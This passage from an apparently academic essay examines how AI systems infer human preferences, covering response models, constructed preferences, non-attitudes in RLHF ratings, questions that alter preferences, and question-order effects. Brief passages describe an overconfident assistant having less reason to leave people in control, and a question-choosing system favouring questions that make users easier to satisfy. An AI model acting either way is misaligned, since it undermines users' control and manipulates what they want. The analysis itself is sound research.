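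*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. The post describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour one theory over the other, but we could use either to make predictions. Preferences are different because a system acts on them. One reply gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may like it, or they may want to stop but be unable to wake up without it. An assistant should keep them supplied in the first case and help them cut down in the second.

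Knowing how someone reached a decision could help us identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may believe his hand is even better and want to flatter him by letting him win. She probably wants the money if she worked out her chances from the cards, and probably wants him to win if she relied on his confident behaviour. But to infer this, we still have to interpret the steps in her reasoning correctly.

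### Assumptions that can separate the explanations

People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. Several methods use such assumptions too, with some success.

One approach assumes that people make particular kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs that infer someone's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers the sharpness β in situations where cognitive biases are likely, so those answers count for less. This method still assumes that people tend to choose the better option, and someone has to decide which answers to distrust.

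*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a person's ranking from how the odds between two options change when a third is added. Suppose someone thinks carefully half the time and picks the best option, and otherwise picks at random. From two options, they choose the best one three-quarters of the time, so the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. From three, they choose it two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time, so the odds in its favour over either of the others are 4 to 1. In the paper's model, the odds always move towards the best option when an option is added. But if careful thought led this person to the worst option, the odds would move towards that one instead, so the method works only if we assume that careful thought favours what the person really prefers.

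Another approach is to ask several kinds of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that when utilities vary around an average, comparisons alone cannot determine their level or scale. Adding two questions about whether an option exceeds a fixed standard solves this. If an option's utility is above 0.4 on 84% of occasions and above 0.6 on 50%, and it follows a normal distribution, its average must be 0.6 and its standard deviation 0.2. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices among three options can reveal how the utilities of different options vary together. These results assume that all the questions draw on the same utilities, but preference reversals are evidence against this for choices and prices.

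Decisions under uncertainty can reveal more than clear-cut ones. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an official who must decide whether to quarantine travellers. If a perfect test shows that a traveller is healthy, nobody would order a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's priorities. Now suppose that the traveller has some symptoms and a probability q of being infected. Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy person and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one. Quarantine has the lower expected cost when

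(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), or q ≥ c

An official who starts ordering quarantines at a 20% risk of infection treats releasing an infected traveller as four times as bad as detaining a healthy one. Laidlaw and Russell show that, under certain conditions, a system can recover how the official weighs these two errors even if the official ignores some of the evidence and the system does not know which.

The calculation assumes that the official judges the risks correctly. If they mistake a 10% risk for a 20% risk, they will start ordering quarantines at 10%, and the system will infer a ratio of nine to one. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is better than an incorrect one. This is reasonable for quarantine, but it fixes in advance which outcomes are bad, so the system only has to infer from the decisions how bad they are.

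*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that, for people who plan over time, observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that varied environments help when a person acts optimally. But varied environments don't help in general when the person's rationality is unknown, because any preferences could then explain their behaviour, even if we observed it in every situation.

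A system can also create a situation in which biased and unbiased users choose differently. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) models users who learn from experience which options work, while the system sees only their choices. If an option works 40% of the time but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it will seem to the user to work 70% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time. To detect confirmation bias, the system can make an option the user trusts fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will stop choosing it, while one who explains away the failures will continue.

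This test relies on knowing what form the bias takes. If biased users overlook some successes, for example, they will see the forced failures just as unbiased users do, and the test may reveal nothing. The test also requires the system to deliberately cause failures for the user.

Response times provide evidence without extra questions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that someone can choose A more often than B even though B has the higher average utility. Suppose A is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B is better by 3 on the other 40%. The person usually chooses A, but B is better by 0.6 on average. If larger differences lead to faster answers, the choices of B will be quick. So if someone chooses A 60% of the time and the choices of B are not much faster, A must be at least as good on average. Here "not much faster" means that, at any time after the question,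 the share of B choices already made is at most 1.5 times the share of A choices already made. This conclusion requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

Response times can also help to separate weak preferences from careless answers. In the model used in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility difference d until it reaches a barrier, whose height a represents how cautious the person is. The chance of choosing A and the average time are

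Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad)) and E[T] = a · tanh(ad) / d

With d = 0.5 and a = 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. With d = 0.25 and a = 2, they choose A just as often but take 3.7 units. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) applied a similar method to choices between sooner and later payments. Including response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested.

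These methods assume that stronger preferences produce faster answers. As *ResponseRank* (2025) acknowledges, the relationship is complex, and a slow answer may mean only that the question took a long time to read. Response times also depend only on the size of the utility difference, so someone who minimises their utility could answer exactly as quickly as someone with the opposite preferences who maximises theirs.

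Finally, users can inspect what the system has inferred and correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, a language model lists features that might explain people's choices in a given area, such as emotional depth and humour for films. After each choice, the system describes three of its inferences in plain language. Users could keep or remove each inference in one version of the experiment, and in another they could change it to any of five levels, from wanting to skip films of that kind to loving them.

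About 450 people took part in an experiment on moral dilemmas and another 450 in one on films. The option to keep or remove inferences improved predictions of other choices by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas, but did not improve them for the films. The five levels improved predictions by 2.3 points for the dilemmas and 2.6 for the films. In every case, users preferred the summaries that included their corrections, even when the predictions were no better.

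This method assumes that people can describe their own preferences accurately. A correction is another answer, so it needs a response model too. If a minimiser's corrections contradict their choices, the system needs a basis for favouring one over the other. The experiments tested the corrections by how well they predicted choices, so they could not show whether a correction had revealed a systematic mistake in those choices.

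### Answers as actions

People also choose their answers based on the consequences they expect. They might simplify a complicated preference to save time, or accept a suggestion to be polite. A traveller who can afford £150 a night may tell a booking assistant that the limit is £100, because they expect it to spend as much as it can. The answer "£100" could therefore come from an honest traveller with a limit of £100 or a bargaining one with a limit of £150. To tell them apart, the response model has to include what each traveller expects the system to do with the answer. The random offers in Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino experiment removed this incentive to bargain.

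Assistance games, in which the user and the system share a goal that only the user knows, provide a formal model of users who take the system's reaction into account. Each time the user acts, the system updates its belief b about the goal θ:

b⁺(θ) ∝ π(a | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

Here π is the chance that a user with goal θ would take action a in situation s when the system's belief is b. In the static model, the chance of an answer does not depend on b, but in an assistance game it does, because a user who wants to convey the goal will consider how the system is likely to interpret each action.

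*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. They have stacked two blocks, and two more will finish the structure. The person wants either an L or another shape. The L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs the next block to go at the side.

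Suppose that the robot starts with a probability of 75% for the L, and assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the L would then place the next block at the side half the time, and someone who wants the other shape would always do so. If the person places it at the side, the probability of the other shape rises to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

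The L is still more probable, so the robot finishes it. The robot also finishes the L if the person puts the block on top instead, so someone who wants the other shape has no way to get it.

A robot that expects people to teach it would interpret the same move differently. It assumes that someone who wants the L would put the next block on top, because that leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the other shape, and if the person is teaching, it can finish that shape correctly. But someone who wants the L and isn't trying to teach may still place the block at the side, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That helps users who understand how the robot will interpret them, but it does not show that the interpretation is right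 for everyone else.

In an assistance game, the user and the assistant always share a goal, so the game can't represent a traveller who understates their budget because they suspect the assistant has different aims. The game also assumes that users know their goal and pursue it competently, which rules out the minimiser.

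## Whether a preference exists before the question

An assistance game assumes that the user has a goal before the assistant learns anything about it, just as Boutilier's model assumes that the user has a utility function. If users work out what they want only when they hear the question, the system starts by estimating something that doesn't exist yet.

In a 1990 passage that Slovic quotes, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of people's values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist in the way that body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second umpire calls pitches as they are. On this view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third umpire says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people commonly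 form their values while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view best.

The static model matches the first umpire's view, or the second's if the error rate is zero. If the third umpire is right, u did not exist before the first answer, so that answer could not have deviated from it.

### What having a preference could mean

Whether a preference exists before the question is asked depends on what a preference is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) contrasts two answers. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing what people do. Mentalists hold that they are real states of mind, which we cannot observe directly but can infer, as physicists infer electrons. Suppose Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. A mentalist would say he went because he wanted coffee and believed the café had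 some and the office did not. A behaviourist would say the want and the belief are a convenient summary of when Franz goes to cafés.

On the behaviourist reading, u exists before the question if what the user would choose already follows a pattern that a utility function fits. Preference reversals are a problem for this reading because people's choices fit one function and the prices they put on the same options fit another. A behaviourist could reply that only choices count.

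This reading also removes some of the identification problem. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Dietrich and List criticise, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. A patient who maximises utility and one with the opposite utilities who minimises it give the same answer to every standard gamble, so on Gul and Pesendorfer's view there would be no further fact about which of them the system is dealing with. The serious drawback is that nobody could then say that one patient gets what they want and the other doesn't, and an answer could be a mistake only in the sense that it didn't fit the patient's other answers.

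Dietrich and List reply that the content of a theory can go well beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. It is also a fallacy to conclude that something doesn't exist because we can't observe it, and scientists often find ways to observe what earlier generations could not. This is a good reason to look for hidden utilities, but it doesn't show that a particular person has one for a particular question. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain many different kinds of result. There is less reason to believe in a utility that explains a person's choices but not the prices they give.

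A preference could also be a disposition to reach a certain judgement after reflection. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has no stored answer, yet any correct method would lead them to 408. Similarly, a patient who has never heard of a treatment may already be disposed to accept it after careful thought. The hidden state can then represent the judgement they would reach, even if people don't carry a list of utilities in their heads. However, this works only if every reasonable way of reflecting would lead the patient to the same judgement. If they would accept the treatment when they consider its benefits first but refuse it when they consider its risks first, u has no single judgement to represent.

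### The argument from construction

Slovic argues that people construct many of their preferences while answering. His case has roughly four steps:

1. If people simply reported preferences they already had, equivalent ways of asking would reveal the same order, apart from random error.
2. Equivalent ways of asking reveal systematically different orders.
3. People reach their answers by methods that depend on the question, such as starting from the prize and adjusting, or going by the most important feature.
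4. So when the options are complex or unfamiliar, people do not have a complete order of preference waiting for someone to ask about it.

The first two steps don't show that no preference exists before the question. A thermometer in the armpit gives systematically lower readings than one under the tongue, but the patient still has a temperature. Similarly, someone with a stable utility and two differently biased ways of expressing it would produce preference reversals. These steps therefore count against the second umpire, but not against the first.

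Slovic describes a 1989 experiment on how people arrive at their answers, in which David Schkade and Eric Johnson recorded how long people looked at the probabilities and payoffs of bets on a computer screen. People who produced reversals, choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other, had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. People whose answers were consistent divided their time in much the same way in both tasks.

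Even so, the multiplication example shows that an answer worked out on the spot can still have been settled in advance. The fourth step also assumes that the person could have worked it out in several ways, with different results, and that nothing about the person makes one result the right one. This is more plausible for some questions than others. Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people about better air quality and a better computer. People tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% contradicted themselves by doing both. Everyone has seen prices for computers, but hardly anyone has bought clean air, so it is hard to say which answer a person's earlier attitudes supported.

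In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue, without relying on reversals, that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to derive specific preferences from more basic values. The model of prenatal testing that Chajewska, Koller and Parr used had 108 outcomes, and it is hard to believe that anyone already has a utility for each one when they arrive at a clinic. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter by the same three psychologists, calls the opposite view "an article of faith" among researchers who study people's values.

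The static model could accommodate this argument if a designer made the basic values the hidden state and computed the specific utilities from them. If a patient cares about independence twice as much as about avoiding pain, and that settles how they should rank two treatments, then the ranking existed in the relevant sense before anyone asked. But Fischhoff and colleagues add that people look for cues when they derive a preference, in a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". A question supplies such cues. If the same basic values produce different preferences under different cues, the system could know those values perfectly and still not know u.

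Basic values might also conflict in ways that cannot be resolved. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people pursue many goals that have no common measure, and that there may be nothing for them to maximise. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design surveys of environmental values should see themselves as architects who help to build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who uncover one.

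### Discovered preferences

The best-known reply came from Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, everyone has coherent preferences, but people facing an unfamiliar task do not always act on them. With enough incentives and experience, they come to make "considered choices" that reflect what they wanted all along. On this view, anomalies are errors in what people state and do not contradict the standard theory. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) explores this interpretation for surveys that inform public policy.

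Plott accepts that early answers depend on how the question is asked, but denies that this is evidence about the underlying preferences. His view has some merit, because experience can teach people both how a procedure works, for instance that they cannot gain by overstating a price, and what they like. Someone who has never eaten an oyster may give varying answers about oysters, then settle on one after eating a few.

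It is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the hypothesis appears to protect expected utility theory from unfavourable experimental results, because a defender can always say that the participants had too little opportunity or incentive to discover their preferences. They therefore worked out what the hypothesis implies about how experiments should be designed. Sugden reports that in the tests he and his colleagues ran, violations of expected utility theory often persisted after people had repeated the task for real money, sometimes in a market.

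If a group's choices and prices agree after twenty rounds, the participants might have discovered their preferences, or they might have made some up in the early rounds and stuck to them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give similar people different early experiences. If a group that starts with high market prices and a group that starts with low ones end up valuing a bet equally, that suggests discovery. If each group stays near the prices it saw first, experience has shaped the values. In the repeated auctions, people's prices followed earlier market prices, which looks more like shaping, at least in part.

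Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott on different grounds. In a comment published in 1996, he complained that Plott used economics to explain rational behaviour and psychology only to explain the rest. He compared this to a science of vision that treated accurate perception as normal and studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a cue for distance. The same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day, so one theory should explain both successes and mistakes.

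This is a strong objection to Plott's method, but it does not show that preferences do not exist. The tree in the fog is a definite distance away, which anyone can check with a tape measure. If preferences were like distances, the first umpire would be right. But researchers have no independent measure of preferences, so they cannot tell which answers were accurate.

### The true self

Kahneman was less opposed to the idea of hidden preferences than his comment on Plott suggests. In February 2015, Sugden sent him a paper criticising behavioural economists who assume that people have coherent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. Sugden thought the paper was in the spirit of that comment, but Kahneman replied that he disagreed with it.

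In the emails, which Sugden published after Kahneman's death, Kahneman accepted that choices depend on context. But he argued that people also have preferences about the context in which they answer. Most would say that their "true self" speaks when they are calm and have time to think, and many who do not save feel that their true self wants to save. People who give inconsistent answers can sometimes tell which answer represents them better.

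In one of Kahneman's examples, a person arrives at a theatre, finds that they have lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. Kahneman informally asked people about both cases, one straight after the other. Those asked about the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy, and did not change their answer when asked about the lost ticket. If people merely wanted to look consistent, the first group should have stuck to not buying. Kahneman took the difference to mean that people regard their answer about the cash as the more reliable one.

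Kahneman thought that for some problems the true self has no answer. Suppose that a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain rescue. When the same programmes are described as a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, people tend to prefer the gamble. Kahneman wrote that "preference is gone" once people see their two answers side by side. He had observed informally that they were "dumbfounded" and that neither wording struck them as closer to what they really wanted.

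Sugden replied that where the true self does have an answer, Kahneman was also assuming a hidden preference, because the true self endorses the choice made in one context and rejects the choice made in the other. He doubted that people think in terms of true selves as much as Kahneman supposed, or that they always side with their calm selves. A dieter might say over breakfast that their true self wants to eat less cake, and say at a birthday party that their true self enjoys life. The dieter's judgement about which choice to endorse would then depend on context, just as the choice itself does.

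Kahneman and Sugden ended up agreeing on more than had first appeared. Kahneman said that the true self's preferences were "certainly not rational in the classic sense", only less unreasonable than some alternatives. Sugden reads this as a retreat from a 1979 passage in which Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. They still disagreed about how often people have a true preference. That is largely an empirical question, and Kahneman's evidence consisted of informal observations. If he was right, u exists for some pairs of options and not for others, and a system that assumes a complete utility function will sometimes attribute a preference to the user that the user does not have.

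### Three users with the same first answer

A probability of one half can mean that the system does not know what the user wants, or that the user has not decided. Suppose a system puts the same standard gamble to three users, and each is as likely to say "yes" as "no" the first time.

| User | What produces the answer | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A fixed utility, equally likely to lie above or below l, with a 3% chance of error each time | 94% |
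| Ben | A mental coin toss each time | 50% |
| Cleo | A coin toss the first time, which she then remembers | Nearly 100% |

With a 3% error rate, Ana contradicts herself on about 6% of repeated questions. She has a preference before the first question, although the system does not know it. Ben never has one, and Cleo has none until she answers. After one "yes" from any of them, the static model assigns a 97% probability to a utility above l. This is correct for Ana and meaningless for Ben. It describes Cleo reasonably well from then on, but if her coin had come up the other way, the model would have assigned 97% to the opposite conclusion and described her just as well.

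Repeating questions can show that Ben has no view on them. Over twenty repeated questions, he will contradict himself about ten times and Ana about once. Political scientists call answers from people who have no view on the matter non-attitudes. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that on some political issues, many people who answered the same question months apart gave answers that looked random.

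Repeating a question does not distinguish Ana from Cleo, even with enough questions to detect the gap between 94% and 100% agreement, because the system does not know either woman's error rate. A more careful Ana would also agree with herself every time. And if Cleo makes up her mind when she first hears the question, then has a 3% chance of error on each answer, including the first, every series of answers is exactly as probable from her as from Ana.

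If a user's earlier decisions predict her answer, something about her had probably settled it before the question was asked. An experimenter could also vary an irrelevant detail before the first question, such as a number on the screen, across a group of similar users. If the detail changed their answers, that would show that some of them had no settled view, but not which ones, because each person can hear a question for the first time only once.

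### Missing preferences in human feedback

The same issue affects the training of language models, because reinforcement learning from human feedback treats people's ratings of answers as evidence of what they value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings may not express a preference at all, and that researchers should check this before they work on better ways to combine them. They sort responses into four kinds:

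| Kind of response | What happened | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person built a judgement from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The task went wrong, for example through misreading | Fix the task or screen the raters |
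| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

One proposal is to test for a genuine preference by checking four kinds of consistency. A person with a genuine preference should give similar answers when the same item comes up later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the order of presentation changes. They should also take similar positions on different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these tests miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

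The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

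Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, not 57% of all ratings, because the cases include only people who had contradicted themselves. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement, since they classified an inconsistency as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference that someone might have about the exchange. That definition almost guarantees the finding that all inconsistencies about greetings were non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may well prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one but have had no idea how many points a friendly one deserves.

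The test of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Three pairs of requests had roughly the same meaning, yet in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one a 100 and the other a 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as signs of constructed preferences, though they acknowledge that genuine but unstable preferences could produce the same gaps. Their data give some reason to doubt their interpretation. The two reactor requests had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording probably mattered. But for a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. Different people may have reacted to the wording in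 opposite ways, or many might have rated even the same wording just as differently on another day.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistency was not just noise around a common view.

However, the researchers measured inconsistency as how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by how much they varied among random sets of that person's ratings. Nobody answered the same question twice. Someone who thinks that a few requests about privacy are dangerous and most are harmless will score as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week, while someone who rates every request on the theme as very harmful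 will score as consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

The verdicts came from simulations that drew five raters at a time. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from everyone, changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts considerably, but this does not show that the excluded people lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a system trained without these people's ratings would be any better.

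Passing all four tests would not establish that a preference existed beforehand. Cleo would pass the first, and she would pass the others too if she applied her new preference to later questions, whatever their wording or order. Spacing the repetitions out, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, makes it harder for people to repeat an answer from memory, but they can still keep a preference they formed while answering. Failing the tests is not conclusive either, because a person with a weak preference and a high error rate will also contradict themselves. The tests still measure how stable an answer is, which helps identify answers a system should not rely on, whether or not the preference came first.

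### Modelling a user with no settled preference

A system can allow for users like Ben by adding a hidden state for having no view. Ghafouri and colleagues do this in their formal framework, where a person may prefer one option, prefer the other, or have no preference. Suppose that a system starts with a 20% probability that the user has no view and answers at random. It divides the remaining 80% equally between a utility above l and one below it, with a 3% error rate. Bayes' rule then gives:

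| Answers so far | Above l | Below l | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Yes | 77.6% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Yes, yes | 88.2% | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| Yes, no | 15.9% | 15.9% | 68.2% |

A single answer does not show whether the user has a view, but contradictory answers to the same question are strong evidence that they do not. The calculation assumes that people without a view toss a new coin each time they are asked. If they instead remember their first answer, as Cleo does, the probability of "no view" is 21% after two matching answers, and asking again barely changes it.

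The designer also needs to assign a utility to each decision in the new state, because the Bellman equation uses the utility of every decision in every hidden state to compare asking with acting. If the designer gives every decision the same value when the user has no view, the system will treat the user as indifferent. The designer could instead favour the safest option, or have the system hand the decision back, but cannot tell from the user's answers which of these is right. People may also have a view on some pairs of outcomes but not on others, so with 108 outcomes, each of the 5,778 pairs might need its own "no view" state.

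Another approach represents the user by a set of utility functions. The user prefers A to B only if every function in the set ranks A higher. If the functions disagree, the user has no preference between them. Suppose that someone is choosing between two jobs that score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Job | Pay | Free time | Utility if pay has a weight of 0.3 | Utility if pay has a weight of 0.7 |
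|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

If the person has settled only that pay deserves a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and free time gets the rest, neither job is better for them. This differs from thinking the jobs equally good, because then a small rise in A's pay would make it the better job. Here, raising A's pay score from 0.9 to 0.95 gives it utilities of 0.495 and 0.755, and the functions still disagree about which job is better. A system could test for this by offering small improvements, although someone who cannot notice small differences would respond in the same way.

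All the utility functions in the set describe the user, so there is nothing left to narrow down. The system's belief state also contains many candidate utility functions, but one of them is supposed to be the true one, and further questions should narrow the field. A system that is unsure which set describes the user needs a belief about sets, which is much harder to compute than a belief about single functions.

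It also needs a rule for acting when the functions disagree. If all weights between 0.3 and 0.7 count equally, the average utility favours job A by 0.60 to 0.55. A cautious rule based on the lowest utility favours B by 0.53 to 0.48. Neither rule comes from the person's preferences. If the system instead treats either choice as acceptable, it could swap the better-paid version of A for B, and later swap B for the original A. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person ends up with a lower salary and no more free time than at the start.

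Finally, the system has to interpret what people do when they must choose between options they cannot compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person in this position will look irrational to an assistant that assumes complete preferences, because they may pick at random and reverse their choice later. In the paper's assistance game, an assistant that is too certain of what the person wants, and considers the person irrational, has less reason to leave them in control of the decision. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants must allow for incomplete preferences.

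One remedy is to let users say that they cannot compare the options. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people otherwise choose an option only because they have to. But a user may also say "I can't compare them" to avoid a hard question, so this answer needs a response model as well. The option would also miss people like those Kahneman described, who had a definite answer to each version of the disease problem and would have had no reason to say "I don't know" until they saw the other version.

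## Questions that change the user's preferences

Cleo had no preference until a question prompted her to form one, and she then kept it. Questions can also change what a user already wants. The static model allows for neither, because it treats a question only as a way to gather information.

Suppose that an assistant is helping a patient choose between an operation and a course of tablets. It asks whether they would accept a 2% risk of permanent numbness in one hand to be rid of their pain. The question could affect the patient in at least four ways:

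| Effect of the question | Example | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| It teaches a fact | The patient didn't know that the operation could cause numbness | They still know it, unless they forget |
| It draws attention to a feature | The patient knew about the risk but hadn't been weighing it | They may have stopped thinking about it |
| It prompts a temporary shift | While making up their mind to refuse, the patient comes to see numbness as worse than before | They see numbness as they used to |
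| It leaves a lasting preference | The patient decides on the spot that numbness is unacceptable | They still think so |

The patient could say "no" in all four cases, so the answer alone does not show which case occurred. The difference matters if an assistant stores the answer for later decisions, because the patient's answer may soon change.

### Letting questions change the hidden state

A POMDP can represent all four effects. The lost robot's movements changed its location, and a question can change the user in the same way. The designer replaces the rule that u never changes with a transition model T(u′ | u, q), the chance that a user with utility u has utility u′ after hearing question q. If the user hears the question, changes and then answers, the new belief is

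P_r(u′) ∝ Pr(r | q, u′) · ∫ T(u′ | u, q) · P(u) du

If a question teaches the user a fact or draws their attention to a feature, the hidden state also has to include what the user knows and which features they are considering. The question can then change those parts without changing the user's basic values. If the question shifts the user's preferences only temporarily, the state can include their usual utility and a displacement from it that shrinks over time. If answering the question, and not just hearing it, changes the user, the designer can add the answer to the state and let the next transition depend on it.

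This flexibility changes what the belief state describes. Suppose that a user's utility for an outcome is equally likely to be above or below l, and that asking whether it is above l moves a fifth of the users who are below l to above it. Of every 100 users, 60 are then above l when they answer. With a 3% error rate, 58.2 of those 60 say "yes", as do 1.2 of the other 40, for a total of 59.4. After a "yes", the probability that the user is now above l is 58.2/59.4, or 98%. But only 48.5 of those 59.4 were above l before the question, so the probability that the user started above l is 82%. The 98% applies to the user's preferences after the question has influenced them, and a different question might have influenced them differently.

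The designer also has to estimate T, the probabilities that a question moves a user from one utility function to another. With ten candidate utility functions, T contains 90 free probabilities for each question, so a list of 100 questions requires 9,000. The static model, in which questions don't change preferences, requires none. The designer can't estimate these probabilities from the answers to the question alone. If 60 of every 100 users say "yes", the question may have changed some of their preferences, or all 60 may have had those preferences already. To distinguish these cases, the designer could withhold the question from a random half of the users and compare the decisions that both halves make later. That would reveal the question's average effect, but not which users it had changed. A system that used T in the Bellman equation to choose questions would also favour those that make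 users easier to satisfy, so the designer would have to decide whether it should serve the user's utility from before or after the question.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games by making the hidden state a set of goals that can grow or shrink. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next set. For example, a user asks a shopping assistant to buy ingredients for a cake, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and after a question from the assistant adds that it must contain no dairy. Exact inference is intractable because users can express any goal in ordinary language, so Ma and colleagues have a language model propose goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. They do not claim that the result is optimal. Their model represents "no dairy" as a new goal, though one of the guests may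 have had an allergy all along.

### A test based on question order

Before adding all this, a designer can check whether the static model is adequate. Suppose a pollster picks half of a group at random and asks them question A and then question B. The other half hear B first. In the static model, the chance that someone answers a to question A and b to question B is

Pr(a, then b) = ∫ Pr(a | A, u) · Pr(b | B, u) · P(u) du = Pr(b, then a)

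The two response probabilities can be multiplied in either order, so each pair of answers should be equally common in both halves of the group, apart from sampling error. This holds whatever utilities people have and however often they make mistakes, so the pollster can run the test without knowing the response model. The calculation assumes that u stays fixed and that neither the first question nor its answer affects the second answer in any other way.

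In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and the same about Al Gore. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, analysed the answers of everyone who said yes or no. Of these people, 49% called both men honest when the question about Clinton came first, and 56% did when the question about Gore came first. The share who called Gore honest was 76% when his question came first and 67% when it came second. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about 2 of 1,000 such polls.

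Three other Gallup polls also showed order effects, but in different directions. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the first-named person or group, then the figure for the other. The last column gives, for each order, the share of people who said yes to one question and no to the other.

| Statement | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second | The two answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
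| Clinton / Gore is honest | 53% / 76% | 59% / 67% | 22.1% / 22.5% |
| Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole is honest | 48% / 69% | 41% / 71% | 40.3% / 40.6% |
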